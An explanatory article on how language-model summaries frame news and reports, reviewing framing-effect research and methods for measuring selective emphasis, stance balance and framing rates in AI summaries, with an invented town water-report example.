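# How AI-written summaries shift readers' emotions and attitudes through framing, and how to measure it

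## What framing is, and what a summary does to a text

Framing means presenting something so that one interpretation of it stands out. A writer can do this without writing anything false, through the choice of facts, their order, the wording and the tone. Researchers in psychology, sociology and political science have mostly studied framing in news reports, speeches and survey questions. The same idea applies to summaries written by language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

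People now come across AI summaries in chatbots, search pages, messaging apps and web browsers. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited three browsers that can summarise a news article on the page (Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet) and found that the summaries removed anger far more often than they added it. Search engines and social media feeds influence which stories people see, but a summariser also rewrites the story before they read it. Summaries are meant to save people from reading the full article, and those who read only the summary have little chance of noticing what was left out.

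### Why every summary frames

Summarizing a text means leaving some facts out, choosing which of the rest comes first, and putting them into words that are usually not the source's own. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, points out that every message takes one form and not another, so nobody can communicate without choosing what to say, what to leave out and how to put it. Shortening a text puts tighter limits on these choices. A long article has room for both a worried resident and a reassuring engineer, but a one-sentence summary may have room for only one of them.

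*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. One article covered a study that had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary names the animals and credits the study, while one model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over its meat products. The paper labels the model's sentence "framed" because it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, and the human sentence "not framed" because it just conveys the event.

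If Flusberg and colleagues are right, every summary is framed. The human writer also made choices, such as leading with donkey. The label "not framed" works better as a matter of degree, meaning that the summary adds no interpretation a trained reader would notice. The model's sentence also omits donkey, buffalo and goat, so its readers get both more drama and less information. If they reacted differently, a researcher could not tell whether the added drama or the missing information was responsible.

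### Entman's definition

Much of the research on news starts from a definition in *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). To frame is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally, or what to do about it. A text need not do all four to count as framed. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Stories that used it treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side.

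Writers can make a fact more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar symbol, but salience also depends on the reader. Entman notes that a single mention deep in a text can be highly salient to someone whose existing beliefs it fits, while another reader can miss a point that the writer stresses heavily. He concludes that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes "frames in communication", the words and presentation a speaker uses, from "frames in thought", what a person sees as relevant to the matter. In his terms, a framing effect occurs when frames in communication shape frames in thought.

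Entman observes that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still give most readers a lopsided view, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does much less to balance it than giving a rival interpretation equal prominence. The same applies to summaries, and checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal the imbalance.

### Three accurate summaries of one report

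Take an invented town, with invented figures. It publishes a dry report on its drinking water, and the main findings are these:

1. Tests found lead in the water of 14 of 100 homes.
2. The highest reading was 22 units, against a limit of 15.
3. The town has replaced three of its 40 old pipes.
4. No one has reported an illness.
5. Officials call the supply safe.
6. Parents are demanding bottled water.

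A plain summary might read:

> Tests found lead in the water of 14 out of 100 homes. The highest reading was 22 units, and the limit is 15. The town has replaced three of its 40 old pipes. No one has reported an illness. Officials say the supply is safe, while parents are demanding bottled water.

An escalated one:

> Parents are demanding bottled water after lead contaminated the water in 14 of 100 homes, with one reading hitting 22 units, nearly 50% over the limit of 15. The town has replaced just three of its 40 old pipes, yet officials insist the supply is safe.

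And a flattened one:

> Officials call the town's water supply safe, and no one has reported an illness. Tests found no lead in 86 of 100 homes. The town has begun replacing its old pipes.

A fact-checker comparing all three summaries with the report would pass them. (A summary claiming that 14 homes were over the limit would contain a factual error, whatever its tone, because the report gives only the highest reading.) The flattened version barely presents a problem, but the escalated version performs all four of Entman's functions in two sentences. It defines contamination as the problem, implies that slow pipe replacement is the cause, makes the officials look bad, and offers bottled water as the remedy.

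### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman separates two kinds of framing that researchers had often treated as one. Equivalence framing describes logically identical information in different words, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment", or "97% fat-free" and "3% fat". The flattened summary does this when it reports 86 homes without lead instead of 14 with it. Most examples swap a positive wording for a negative one, but Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts changes of scale, such as giving a figure per day or per year.

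Emphasis framing means stressing some true considerations over others so that readers give them more weight. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Brugman's is homelessness, where one writer stresses a child's right to safe housing and another stresses the cost of emergency shelters, and both can be accurate. In the water example, the escalated summary opens with the parents and the flattened one opens with the officials.

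Emphasis framing dominates the research. Brugman reports that it accounts for about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments. Some scholars think this was a mistake. In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) want the field to drop the general word "framing" and return to studying equivalence. They object that emphasis experiments usually give two groups different content. If one group reacts more strongly, its text may simply have contained the better argument, and the result would then be persuasion rather than framing. Brugman counters that politicians and journalists stress the parts of an issue that suit their case, rather than confining themselves to logical equivalents, and that experiments that ignore this miss much of real political talk.

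Summarisers routinely drop facts, so a study that compares only equivalent wordings would miss most of what they do. But once a summary leaves out a fact, nobody can attribute a reader's reaction to presentation alone.

### Two senses of "framing alone"

The claim that a summary moved its readers "through framing alone" can mean two things. In the strict sense, two accurate texts contain the same facts and differ only in order, wording or tone. In the broad sense, both texts are accurate, but one may omit facts that the other keeps.

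The plain and escalated summaries come close to a strict pair, because the escalated one lacks only the fact that no one has reported an illness. If that fact were added at the end, both texts would contain all six findings, and any difference between their readers would have to come from how the texts present them. The flattened summary omits that a home exceeded the limit and that parents are asking for bottled water. If its readers worry less than readers of the plain version, they may just be responding sensibly to what they know. Omitting a true fact changes what readers know, and only the broad sense of framing covers that.

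This division does not exactly match the one between equivalence and emphasis framing. Two summaries can keep all six findings but stress different ones through the order of the findings and the length given to each, which is both emphasis framing and framing alone in the strict sense.

Even a strict pair of frames, which holds the stated facts constant, cannot hold constant everything readers might infer from them. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logical equivalence is too weak a standard. They propose "information equivalence", which holds only when people can infer nothing relevant from the choice of wording. Ordinary speech often fails that test. As Sahn, Stoker and Lerman explain the argument in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, speakers tend to use positive wordings for good performance and negative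 ones for bad. Sports analysts, for example, talk about the wins of a team that is doing well and the losses of a team that is doing badly. So a reader can reasonably take "no lead in 86 of 100 homes" as a hint that 86 is a good result. It is less clear whether readers take such hints from a machine, though a model that learned from human writing probably reproduces the pattern.

### From source to summary to reader

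Researchers can find out how a summary differs from its source by comparing the two texts. To find out whether the difference changes readers' attitudes or emotions, they need to test readers, preferably by randomly assigning them to different summaries. Given Entman's warning, comparing the texts cannot substitute for testing readers.

Three features of the text matter for the first step. Selective emphasis is what a summary keeps, leads with, shortens or omits, compared with its source. The flattened version drops findings 2 and 6 and shrinks finding 3 to "has begun". Loaded wording carries a judgement beyond the fact it reports. "Just three" gives the same number as "three" but implies that it is too small, and "insist", unlike "call", suggests that the officials may be wrong. Emotional tone is the amount and kind of feeling that the text expresses.

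Judging tone requires a standard of comparison. A summary of a furious newspaper column may be furious because the column was, without the summariser escalating anything. The escalated summary clearly expresses more emotion than the town's dry report. Whether it is more alarming than the situation deserves is a separate question that depends on what 22 units of lead does to a child, which comparing the two texts can't reveal. The features also overlap. "Contaminated" is both a judgement and an emotional word, and moving the parents to the front changes both emphasis and tone.

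### What can change in the reader

For the second step, researchers usually measure attitudes, emotions or both. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as trust in the town's officials or support for spending public money on bottled water. An emotion is a shorter-lived feeling, such as fear or anger. Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Sadness is unpleasant and fairly calm, while fear is unpleasant and agitated. Anger is close to fear on both scales, but angry and frightened people may want quite different things, so in many studies researchers also ask about each emotion by name. They measure the emotion a text expresses separately from the emotion its reader feels, because people can be frightened by a flat account of a dangerous reading or bored by a breathless one.

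To say how large an effect is, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual answers typically fall from the average):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d is expressed in standard deviations, readers can compare studies that used different scales.

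In a January 2020 experiment, Sahn and colleagues told some Americans that 20% of the nation's water treatment systems had delivered unsafe water, and told others that 80% had delivered safe water. The group that read "unsafe" was 0.53 points angrier on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.8 points, so d was about 0.29. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "unsafe" group would be angrier than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the framing had no effect. When asked how much priority the government should give to the problem, the two groups differed by only 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

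## What framing does to readers of human-written texts

### The disease problem

The experiment on unsafe water follows a famous design from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined a disease outbreak that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted, and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of the students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the first programme, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

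Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. If a gamble yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q, its overall value is

V = π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

where v is the value a person places on an outcome and π is the weight they give to a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that v grows with the square root of the number of lives and that people take probabilities at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth a third of √600, about 8.2. The sure programme wins easily. Counted in deaths, the sure programme costs √400, which is 20, and the gamble costs two-thirds of √600, about 16.3,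 so now the gamble looks less bad. The word "saved" invites readers to count from 600 deaths, and "die" invites them to count from none.

A second example is closer to what a health summary might contain. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when they read that it worked in half of all cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally common virus strains with identical symptoms.

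The disease problem has replicated well, though the effect is smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated it with 6,271 people in 36 samples as part of Many Labs, a project that retested thirteen psychological findings. They found an effect size (d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If choices split about evenly overall, that is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the groups, compared with 50 among the original students. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. It differed little between participants in the United States and abroad, or between those tested in a laboratory and online.

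Wording effects can also grow when an experiment is repeated. Klein and colleagues repeated a 1941 survey experiment in which 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them, although the two answers amount to the same thing. The effect size (d) rose from 0.65 in the original to 1.96 in the replication.

In both experiments, people had to answer a pointed question right after reading a sentence or two. Someone skimming a news summary has more facts to weigh and usually no choice to make.

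### From survey questions to news stories

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports an experiment on the Ku Klux Klan rally that Druckman uses to illustrate emphasis framing. People watched one of two local television reports about the rally, one treating it as a question of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free speech report were more tolerant of the Klan. The researchers then found the same effect with a simulated electronic news service, which is closer to how people read summaries today.

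Two news reports rarely contain exactly the same facts, so Cacciatore and colleagues' objection applies here. Viewers of the public order report may have learned something about the rally that the others did not. In a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Leeper and Slothuus argue that emphasis experiments often give participants new information as well as changing the emphasis, and that the information does more to change opinions. If they are right, a summariser probably changes readers' opinions more by dropping a fact than by moving it to the second paragraph.

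### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and gives the broadest estimate for politics. On average across contexts, framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on behaviour. In the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames, the effects were small. If "medium" means a Cohen's d of about 0.5, a randomly chosen reader of one version would lean further towards its framing than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 64% of the time. For a small effect of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

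The pooled effect on attitudes probably includes a good deal of ordinary persuasion by content, because emphasis experiments dominate the political literature. It also depends on which experiments were published, and striking results are easier to publish. The gap between attitudes and behaviour is not very surprising, because changing an answer on a seven-point scale takes no effort, while voting, donating or buying bottled water does, and also depends on much more than the last thing a person read.

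The results of the disease problem also don't carry over to every choice between positive and negative wording. O'Keefe and Jensen (2007) pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, some of which stressed the benefits of following the advice and others the disadvantages of ignoring it. The positive messages were more persuasive, but only slightly (r = 0.03, or a d of about 0.06), and messages about dental hygiene seemed to account for the difference. The disease problem measures whether people prefer a gamble to a certainty, while these messages try to persuade people to do something, such as floss. Most summaries are more like the flossing messages than the disease problem.

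### How a frame reaches an opinion

Nelson and colleagues found that the public order report changed how people judged the Klan rally by making public order seem more important. Viewers already knew that rallies can become disorderly, and the report led them to give that fact more weight. The study found no support for another explanation, that the report brought disorder to mind and people judged the rally by whatever came to mind first. Ideas about free speech and public order were about equally accessible whichever report people had seen.

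Order can also change what seems relevant. In a 1950 experiment, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, using North Korea as the communist country for American participants, and found an effect size of d = 0.30. The usual explanation is that the first question makes people feel they should answer the second consistently. The experiment used survey questions rather than a news story, but it suggests that an opening sentence can affect how readers judge the sentences after it.

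Feelings offer another route. In *Dealing with Feelings* (2013), Lecheler, Schuck and de Vreese tested whether four emotions carried the effect of a news frame on people's opinions. In their sample of 161 people, anger and enthusiasm did, while fear and contentment did not. Researchers usually estimate such a route by multiplying two numbers:

effect through anger = (effect of the frame on anger) × (link between anger and opinion)

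If a frame raises anger by 0.5 points, and each extra point of anger goes with 0.3 points less support for a policy, the estimated effect through anger is a 0.15-point drop in support. The 0.3 figure is the less reliable of the two because researchers randomly assign frames but not anger, and people who dislike a policy may get angry because they dislike it. With only 161 participants, the study could also have missed a modest role for fear.

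Still, the difference between anger and fear matters for summaries, because only anger mediated the effect here. A measure of valence and arousal would barely distinguish the two. If calmer texts make readers calmer, the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited, which mostly removed anger, may have weakened one of the better-supported ways that framing changes opinions.

### What weakens a frame

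**Competing frames.** In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault argued that framing experiments exaggerate how easily people are led, because people in a democracy normally hear more than one side. They gave some people one frame and others two opposing frames. People given one frame tended to move towards it, while those given both tended to take the position that fitted their existing values.

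In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested how competing frames affect opinion. In one experiment, participants read about a proposal to limit urban growth. A strong frame in favour was that it would preserve open space, and a strong frame against was that it would make housing more expensive. Opposing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. A strong frame had more influence than a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame opposed by a strong one could push opinion away from the side it supported.

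This is only partly good news, because a strong frame is one that people find compelling, and an alarming claim can be compelling without good evidence. Hearing both sides may also just return people to their earlier opinions, which helps only if they had already thought about the issue.

**Firm opinions.** Lecheler, de Vreese and Slothuus (2009), in *Issue Importance as a Moderator of Framing Effects*, found large framing effects on an issue that people considered unimportant and none on one they considered important. Someone who has argued about immigration for years is unlikely to be swayed by which considerations a journalist emphasizes, but the same person may have no view on the permitted level of lead in water.

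Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) tested whether frames still shift opinion when readers distrust the source. A frame credited to the *New York Times* shifted opinion about a hate group's rally, but the same frame credited to the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, did not. In a related test in Many Labs, Klein and colleagues found that people agreed more with a quotation when they thought it came from George Washington than when they thought it came from Osama bin Laden (d = 0.32).

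Framing effects fade over time, but there is less evidence on how fast. In *Getting Real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese questioned 625 people immediately after they read a framed story, or a day, a week or two weeks later. The effect was surprisingly persistent, particularly among people who knew a moderate amount about politics. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people receive competing messages at different times, they often give most weight to the latest one. A rival frame that arrives a week later may therefore replace the first one instead of balancing it.

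### When responding to a frame is reasonable

Sher and McKenzie argue that people who respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions are not necessarily irrational. Tversky and Kahneman had treated the disease problem as a violation of rational choice, since preferring one of two logically identical descriptions seems to be a mistake. But people tend to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago and half full if it was empty. Listeners who know this can use the speaker's wording as evidence about the glass, beyond what they could infer from the measurement alone.

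The same argument applies to more serious choices. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, discuss a medical treatment that people rate more highly when told how many patients survive for five years than when told how many die within that time. A doctor who mentions the deaths may be hinting that the treatment is worse than the alternatives, so the patient has good reason to take the wording into account.

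Even the disease problem may involve some of this. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, "400 people will die" becomes "at least 400", and the two programmes are no longer equivalent. When Mandel specified exact numbers, the framing effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found the effect after trying to remove the ambiguity, so the dispute remains open.

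Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested the argument more directly. They gave 597 American adults a short report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half that boys do as well as girls. Each wording makes the group named second the standard of comparison. Everyone then had to choose which group was naturally better.

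Afterwards, the researchers asked people which part of the report had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not mention the comparison, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% chose boys when girls were. The gap was smaller among everyone else, at 51% compared with 29%.

The participants also took a test of how well they could infer a speaker's beliefs from such sentences. For example, they had to work out what a journalist believed about two invented groups from the order in which the journalist named them. People who had chosen the group that served as the standard got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for the rest and 50% expected from guessing. So the better readers were more likely to show the framing effect, which is evidence against the idea that framing works mainly on careless people. A second experiment found the same link with groups that have no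 stereotype about maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. But in that experiment, people who recognised the sentence's influence no longer discounted it. People seem to discount an implication when they already have a reason to reject it.

This supports half of Sher and McKenzie's case. The participants were right that "girls do as well as boys" hints at a belief about boys, but they had less reason to adopt that belief, since the report said the scores were equal. Readers can correctly infer what a writer believes, but whether they should agree depends on whether the writer knows something they don't.

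### When a model chose the frame

A reader's inference from wording is only as good as the connection between the wording and the facts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose someone reads "no lead in 86 of 100 homes" and wonders whether the town is doing better or worse than similar towns. Then

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of this wording if the town is doing better ÷ chance of this wording if it is doing worse)

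Suppose the town's engineer would choose the reassuring wording 70% of the time if the result was good by local standards and 30% of the time if it was bad. A reader who initially thought good and bad results equally likely should now put the chance of a good result at 70%. But if the sentence came from a language model that uses reassuring wording 90% of the time whatever the result, the likelihood ratio is one. The wording gives no information about the water, so the reader should stay at 50%. They will still move to 70% if they interpret the model's wording as they would the engineer's.

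Another Many Labs experiment suggests that people make this kind of mistake. Klein and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day, using a scale that started at either "up to half an hour" or "up to two and a half hours". People given the higher scale reported watching more (d = 0.49). The usual explanation is that they took the scale as a guide to what was normal, which is sensible if the survey designer knows what is normal. But the researchers had assigned the scales at random, so the scale a person received contained no information about viewing habits.

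A model's wording can still be informative. When a summariser copies "no lead in 86 of 100 homes" from the town's report, the reader can infer something about the town officials who wrote it. The model's wording may also reflect what it learned in training about usual lead levels. But the wording may instead come from a general tendency to sound upbeat, a company's instructions about tone, or the user's question. Someone who asks whether the water is dangerous may well get a summary about danger and take it as a sign that the water is dangerous.

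All of these can produce the same sentence. A regular reader of a newspaper learns its leanings and can allow for them, but a model's habits may differ between topics and change with the next version. Flusberg and colleagues point out that people can always reframe an issue for themselves, which is easy with numbers. Anyone who turns "86 without" into "14 with" has both versions and no longer depends on the model's wording. It is much harder to do this with a fact the summary left out.

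### One summary, read alone

Someone who reads only an AI summary is much like a participant in a one-sided framing experiment. The larger effects in Amsalem and Zoizner's analysis are therefore more relevant than the small ones from studies with competing frames. A summary that keeps only one side of a two-sided article makes this worse by removing the competing frame.

Even so, an ordinary summary should usually have less than a medium-sized effect. Many experiments compare two frames that pull in opposite directions. If their readers differ by a d of 0.5, and readers of a plain text would fall halfway between them, each frame has shifted its readers by only 0.25. Experimenters also write their frames to be noticeable, so the effects they find are probably larger than those of a summary generated without instructions about tone. It seems reasonable to guess that a clearly lopsided summary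 would shift attitudes by 0.1 to 0.25, emotions by a similar amount, and behaviour by almost nothing.

Framing should have a larger effect on subjects that readers know and care little about, which are probably the subjects where people are most content with a summary. Readers who trust a chatbot as little as the *National Enquirer* should barely change their views, while those who see it as a neutral reference work may be swayed more than they would be by a newspaper with known politics.

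The influence of one summary should also fade unless later texts repeat its framing. Ordinarily, the next article comes from a different writer with different habits, but a person who gets all their news through one model may see the same emphasis again the next day. Most framing experiments show people a single text once, so we can learn little from them about the effect of a year of repetition.

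## Measuring selective emphasis

Selective emphasis is a difference between a source and its summary, so researchers have to compare the two to measure it. They can split the source into single facts and check what happened to each one in the summary. The invented water report is already divided into six findings, so it is easy to check by hand.

### Following each fact into the summary

Each item on the list should contain only one fact. "Fourteen homes had lead, and parents want bottled water" should be split, because a summary could include the first fact and omit the second. The researcher then picks a conclusion that readers might draw, here that people in the town should worry about their water, and labels each fact as worrying, reassuring or neutral. It is best to do this before reading any summary, because alarming wording in a summary can make a fact seem more worrying. Finally,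 the researcher records which facts each summary includes and where they appear.

| Finding in the report | Label | Plain | Escalated | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead in 14 of 100 homes | Worrying | 1st | 2nd | 3rd, as 86 without lead |
| 2. Highest reading 22, limit 15 | Worrying | 2nd | 3rd | Dropped |
| 3. Three of 40 old pipes replaced | Neutral | 3rd | 4th | 4th, without the numbers |
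| 4. No reported illness | Reassuring | 4th | Dropped | 2nd |
| 5. Officials call the supply safe | Reassuring | 5th | 5th | 1st |
| 6. Parents demand bottled water | Worrying | 6th | 1st | Dropped |

Finally, the researcher works out what share of each text's facts falls on each side, and subtracts the reassuring share from the worrying share.

| Text | Worrying | Neutral | Reassuring | Difference (points) |
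|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and plain summary | 50% | 17% | 33% | +17 |
| Escalated summary | 60% | 20% | 20% | +40 |
| Flattened summary | 25% | 25% | 50% | −25 |

Compared with the report, the escalated summary is 23 points closer to worry and the flattened one is 42 points closer to reassurance. The escalated summary has the smaller shift because it drops only one fact, though it reads as the more manipulative of the two. Most of its drama comes from order and wording, which a count of facts doesn't measure.

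The count would be the same wherever the parents' demand for bottled water appeared. Researchers can score position separately, for instance with a primacy score, or count the words given to worrying and reassuring facts. The escalated summary gives 28 of its 46 words to worrying facts and seven to reassuring ones. The plain summary gives 29 of its 51 words to worrying facts and 12 to reassuring ones.

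Some of the labels are debatable. A researcher could reasonably label the replacement of three pipes out of 40 as worrying because it is slow progress. The escalated summary would then differ from the report by 27 points instead of 23, and the flattened one by 33 instead of 42. The directions of the differences stay the same, but their sizes depend on the label.

Researchers must also choose whether to label facts or sentences. The table labels facts, so finding 1 counts as kept, and still worrying, even when it appears as "no lead in 86 of 100 homes". A researcher who labelled that sentence instead would call it reassuring, and the flattened summary would then score −75. Labelling facts measures what the summariser selected separately from how it worded the selection, which sentence labels mix together.

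The count also gives every fact equal weight. A reading above the limit probably matters more to a family than other parents' demands, which may be a reaction to it. Experts could weight the facts, but the result would then depend on how dangerous they think the water is.

One summary proves little in any case. Suppose a summariser dropped one of the six findings at random. It would drop a reassuring one a third of the time, and the result would be the same 23-point shift as in the escalated summary. Half of the time it would drop a worrying finding, for a shift of 17 points the other way, and dropping the neutral one would add about 3 points. These average out to zero:

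(2 × 23.3 + 1 × 3.3 − 3 × 16.7) / 6 = 0

So the sign of a bias is an average shift that stays away from zero over many summaries, preferably of many different sources.

Most researchers don't have enough labour to do this for thousands of summaries, so they often use a model judge, a language model that labels texts. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) describes an early example, in which GPT-4 scored how much a summary of several news articles drew on each article. In *REFER* (2025), a method for summarising collections of opinions, one model works out how common each opinion is in the source, another compares a draft summary with those proportions, and a third revises the draft to match them.

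### Stance entropy

A cruder approach leaves out the source and asks only how evenly a text is divided between the sides. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, used it to check news articles that language models had rewritten for an experiment. They had each sentence classified as supporting, neutral or opposing, and calculated the stance entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

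Here p is the share of sentences with a given label, and the sum runs over the three labels. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the label of a random sentence. It is zero if all the sentences have the same label, and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 when each label has a third of them.

For a text with 40% supporting, 20% neutral and 40% opposing sentences,

H = 0.529 + 0.464 + 0.529 = 1.52

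and for one with 70%, 20% and 10%,

H = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16

The lower score correctly indicates that the second text is less balanced. But a text with 10% supporting, 20% neutral and 70% opposing sentences also scores 1.16, because the formula adds the same three numbers in a different order. Entropy therefore measures imbalance but not its direction, so two summarisers that leaned equally far in opposite directions would get the same score.

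It can also mislead about balance. A text split evenly between the two sides, with no neutral sentences, scores 1.00, lower than the lopsided text above. If we count facts instead of sentences in the water example, the report scores 1.46, the escalated summary 1.37 and the flattened summary 1.50. By this measure, the flattened summary is more balanced than the report, even though it leaves out the reading above the limit.

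The signed difference from the water example avoids these mistakes. It gives +60 points for the 70/20/10 text, −60 for its mirror image, and zero for both of the evenly split ones. However, it also gives zero for a text made up entirely of neutral sentences, so it can't distinguish that text from an evenly split one. The Wasserstein distance can, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) uses it to compare how source articles and their summaries portray the people and organisations they mention most. The distance is roughly the share of the text that would have to change category, multiplied by how far it would have to move. With the three labels one step apart, the escalated water summary is 0.23 from the report and the flattened one is 0.42. These are the same sizes as the signed differences, but a distance is never negative, so a researcher still needs the sign to know the direction of the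 shift.

Khatiwada and colleagues' results suggest that stance entropy only weakly separates balanced texts from one-sided ones. Their balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and their one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22. The balanced versions scored higher, as expected, but the gaps are small given that models had been told to leave opposing views out of the one-sided versions. Entropy can't exceed 1.00 when only two labels are used, so the classifier must have found sentences of all three kinds in the supposedly one-sided versions. Either the models didn't fully follow their instructions, or the classifier made mistakes.

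### How often summaries frame the news

Pastorino and Moosavi asked the simpler question of whether a summary frames its subject at all. They collected 15,499 BBC article summaries generated by 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used three models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) to label each summary as framed or not framed, and took the majority label.

To check the judges, a linguist labelled 320 of the summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. Agreement between experts and judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.62. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

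κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If about half the summaries are framed, the experts and the judges would agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.62 then means that they agreed on about 81%. That is respectable for something as hard to define as framing, but they still disagreed on roughly one label in five.

Pastorino and Moosavi used these disagreements to correct the judges' totals. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the judges' "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the judges had called "not framed". So if the judges label 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the estimate is

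0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 = 53%

This is about the same as the rate for human-written summaries of political news, which was the highest human rate among the six topics. The lowest was 31%, for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did in health and science. Smaller systems often fell below the human rate, partly because many of their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation. Extra training on the BBC summaries was also associated with less framing.

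The corrected estimate can only fall between 16.3%, if the judges call no summaries framed, and 77.8%, if they call every summary framed. Results near either end are the least reliable. If the judges labelled about half of the expert sample as framed, which fits the reported kappa, they would have caught about 83% of the framed summaries and wrongly flagged about 21% of the others. With the same error rates, they would flag about 27% of the summaries from a system that framed only 10%, and the correction would raise that to 33%. This should not change the ranking of systems, but the true gaps between them, and between models and people, may be wider than the published ones. The experts also checked only model-written summaries, so nobody knows whether the judges make the same errors on human writing.

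The yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how strong the framing is, so a summary with one pointed adjective counts the same as one that blames a minister for a disaster. Two systems could have equal rates even if one frames much more heavily or they lean in opposite directions. The strongest systems tested date from around GPT-4's generation, so the rates may be a poor guide to current models.

Most importantly, the label records whether the summary contains a frame, not whether the summariser added it. If a BBC article presents a strike as a threat to patients and the summary does too, the summary counts as framed. Comparing models with human writers on the same articles helps control for the source material, but it shows only that models frame more often than BBC journalists.

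### Comparing headlines with the originals

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, measured change directly, though only for headlines on a single story. They had five models write new headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They used 12 variations of the request and compared the results with the news outlets' original headlines.

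The political lean rarely changed much. The new headline significantly strengthened the original's lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The emphasis changed more, with all five models mentioning ethnicity more often than the original headlines did and using the word "migrant" less. In one case, the original headline was about how Haitians and other residents of Springfield were responding to the attention, while the model's was about Trump's claims causing controversy there. Both headlines are accurate, but the model's no longer focuses on the residents.

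Models also differed in whether their headlines kept the most important fact in the story, that the claim was false. Of the headlines, 53.3% corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% corrected it by implication (for example, by calling it "debunked") and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left it uncorrected in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama 4 Maverick in 24.8%. Measuring political lean alone would not have captured most of these differences.

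### When a fact survives without its limits

A summary can keep a fact and drop the words that limit it. If "tests found lead in the water of 14 of 100 homes" becomes "homes in the town have lead in their water", someone using a checklist of findings would still mark this one as kept. Science summaries are a good place to look for this because researchers usually state which people they studied, for how long, and how sure they are.

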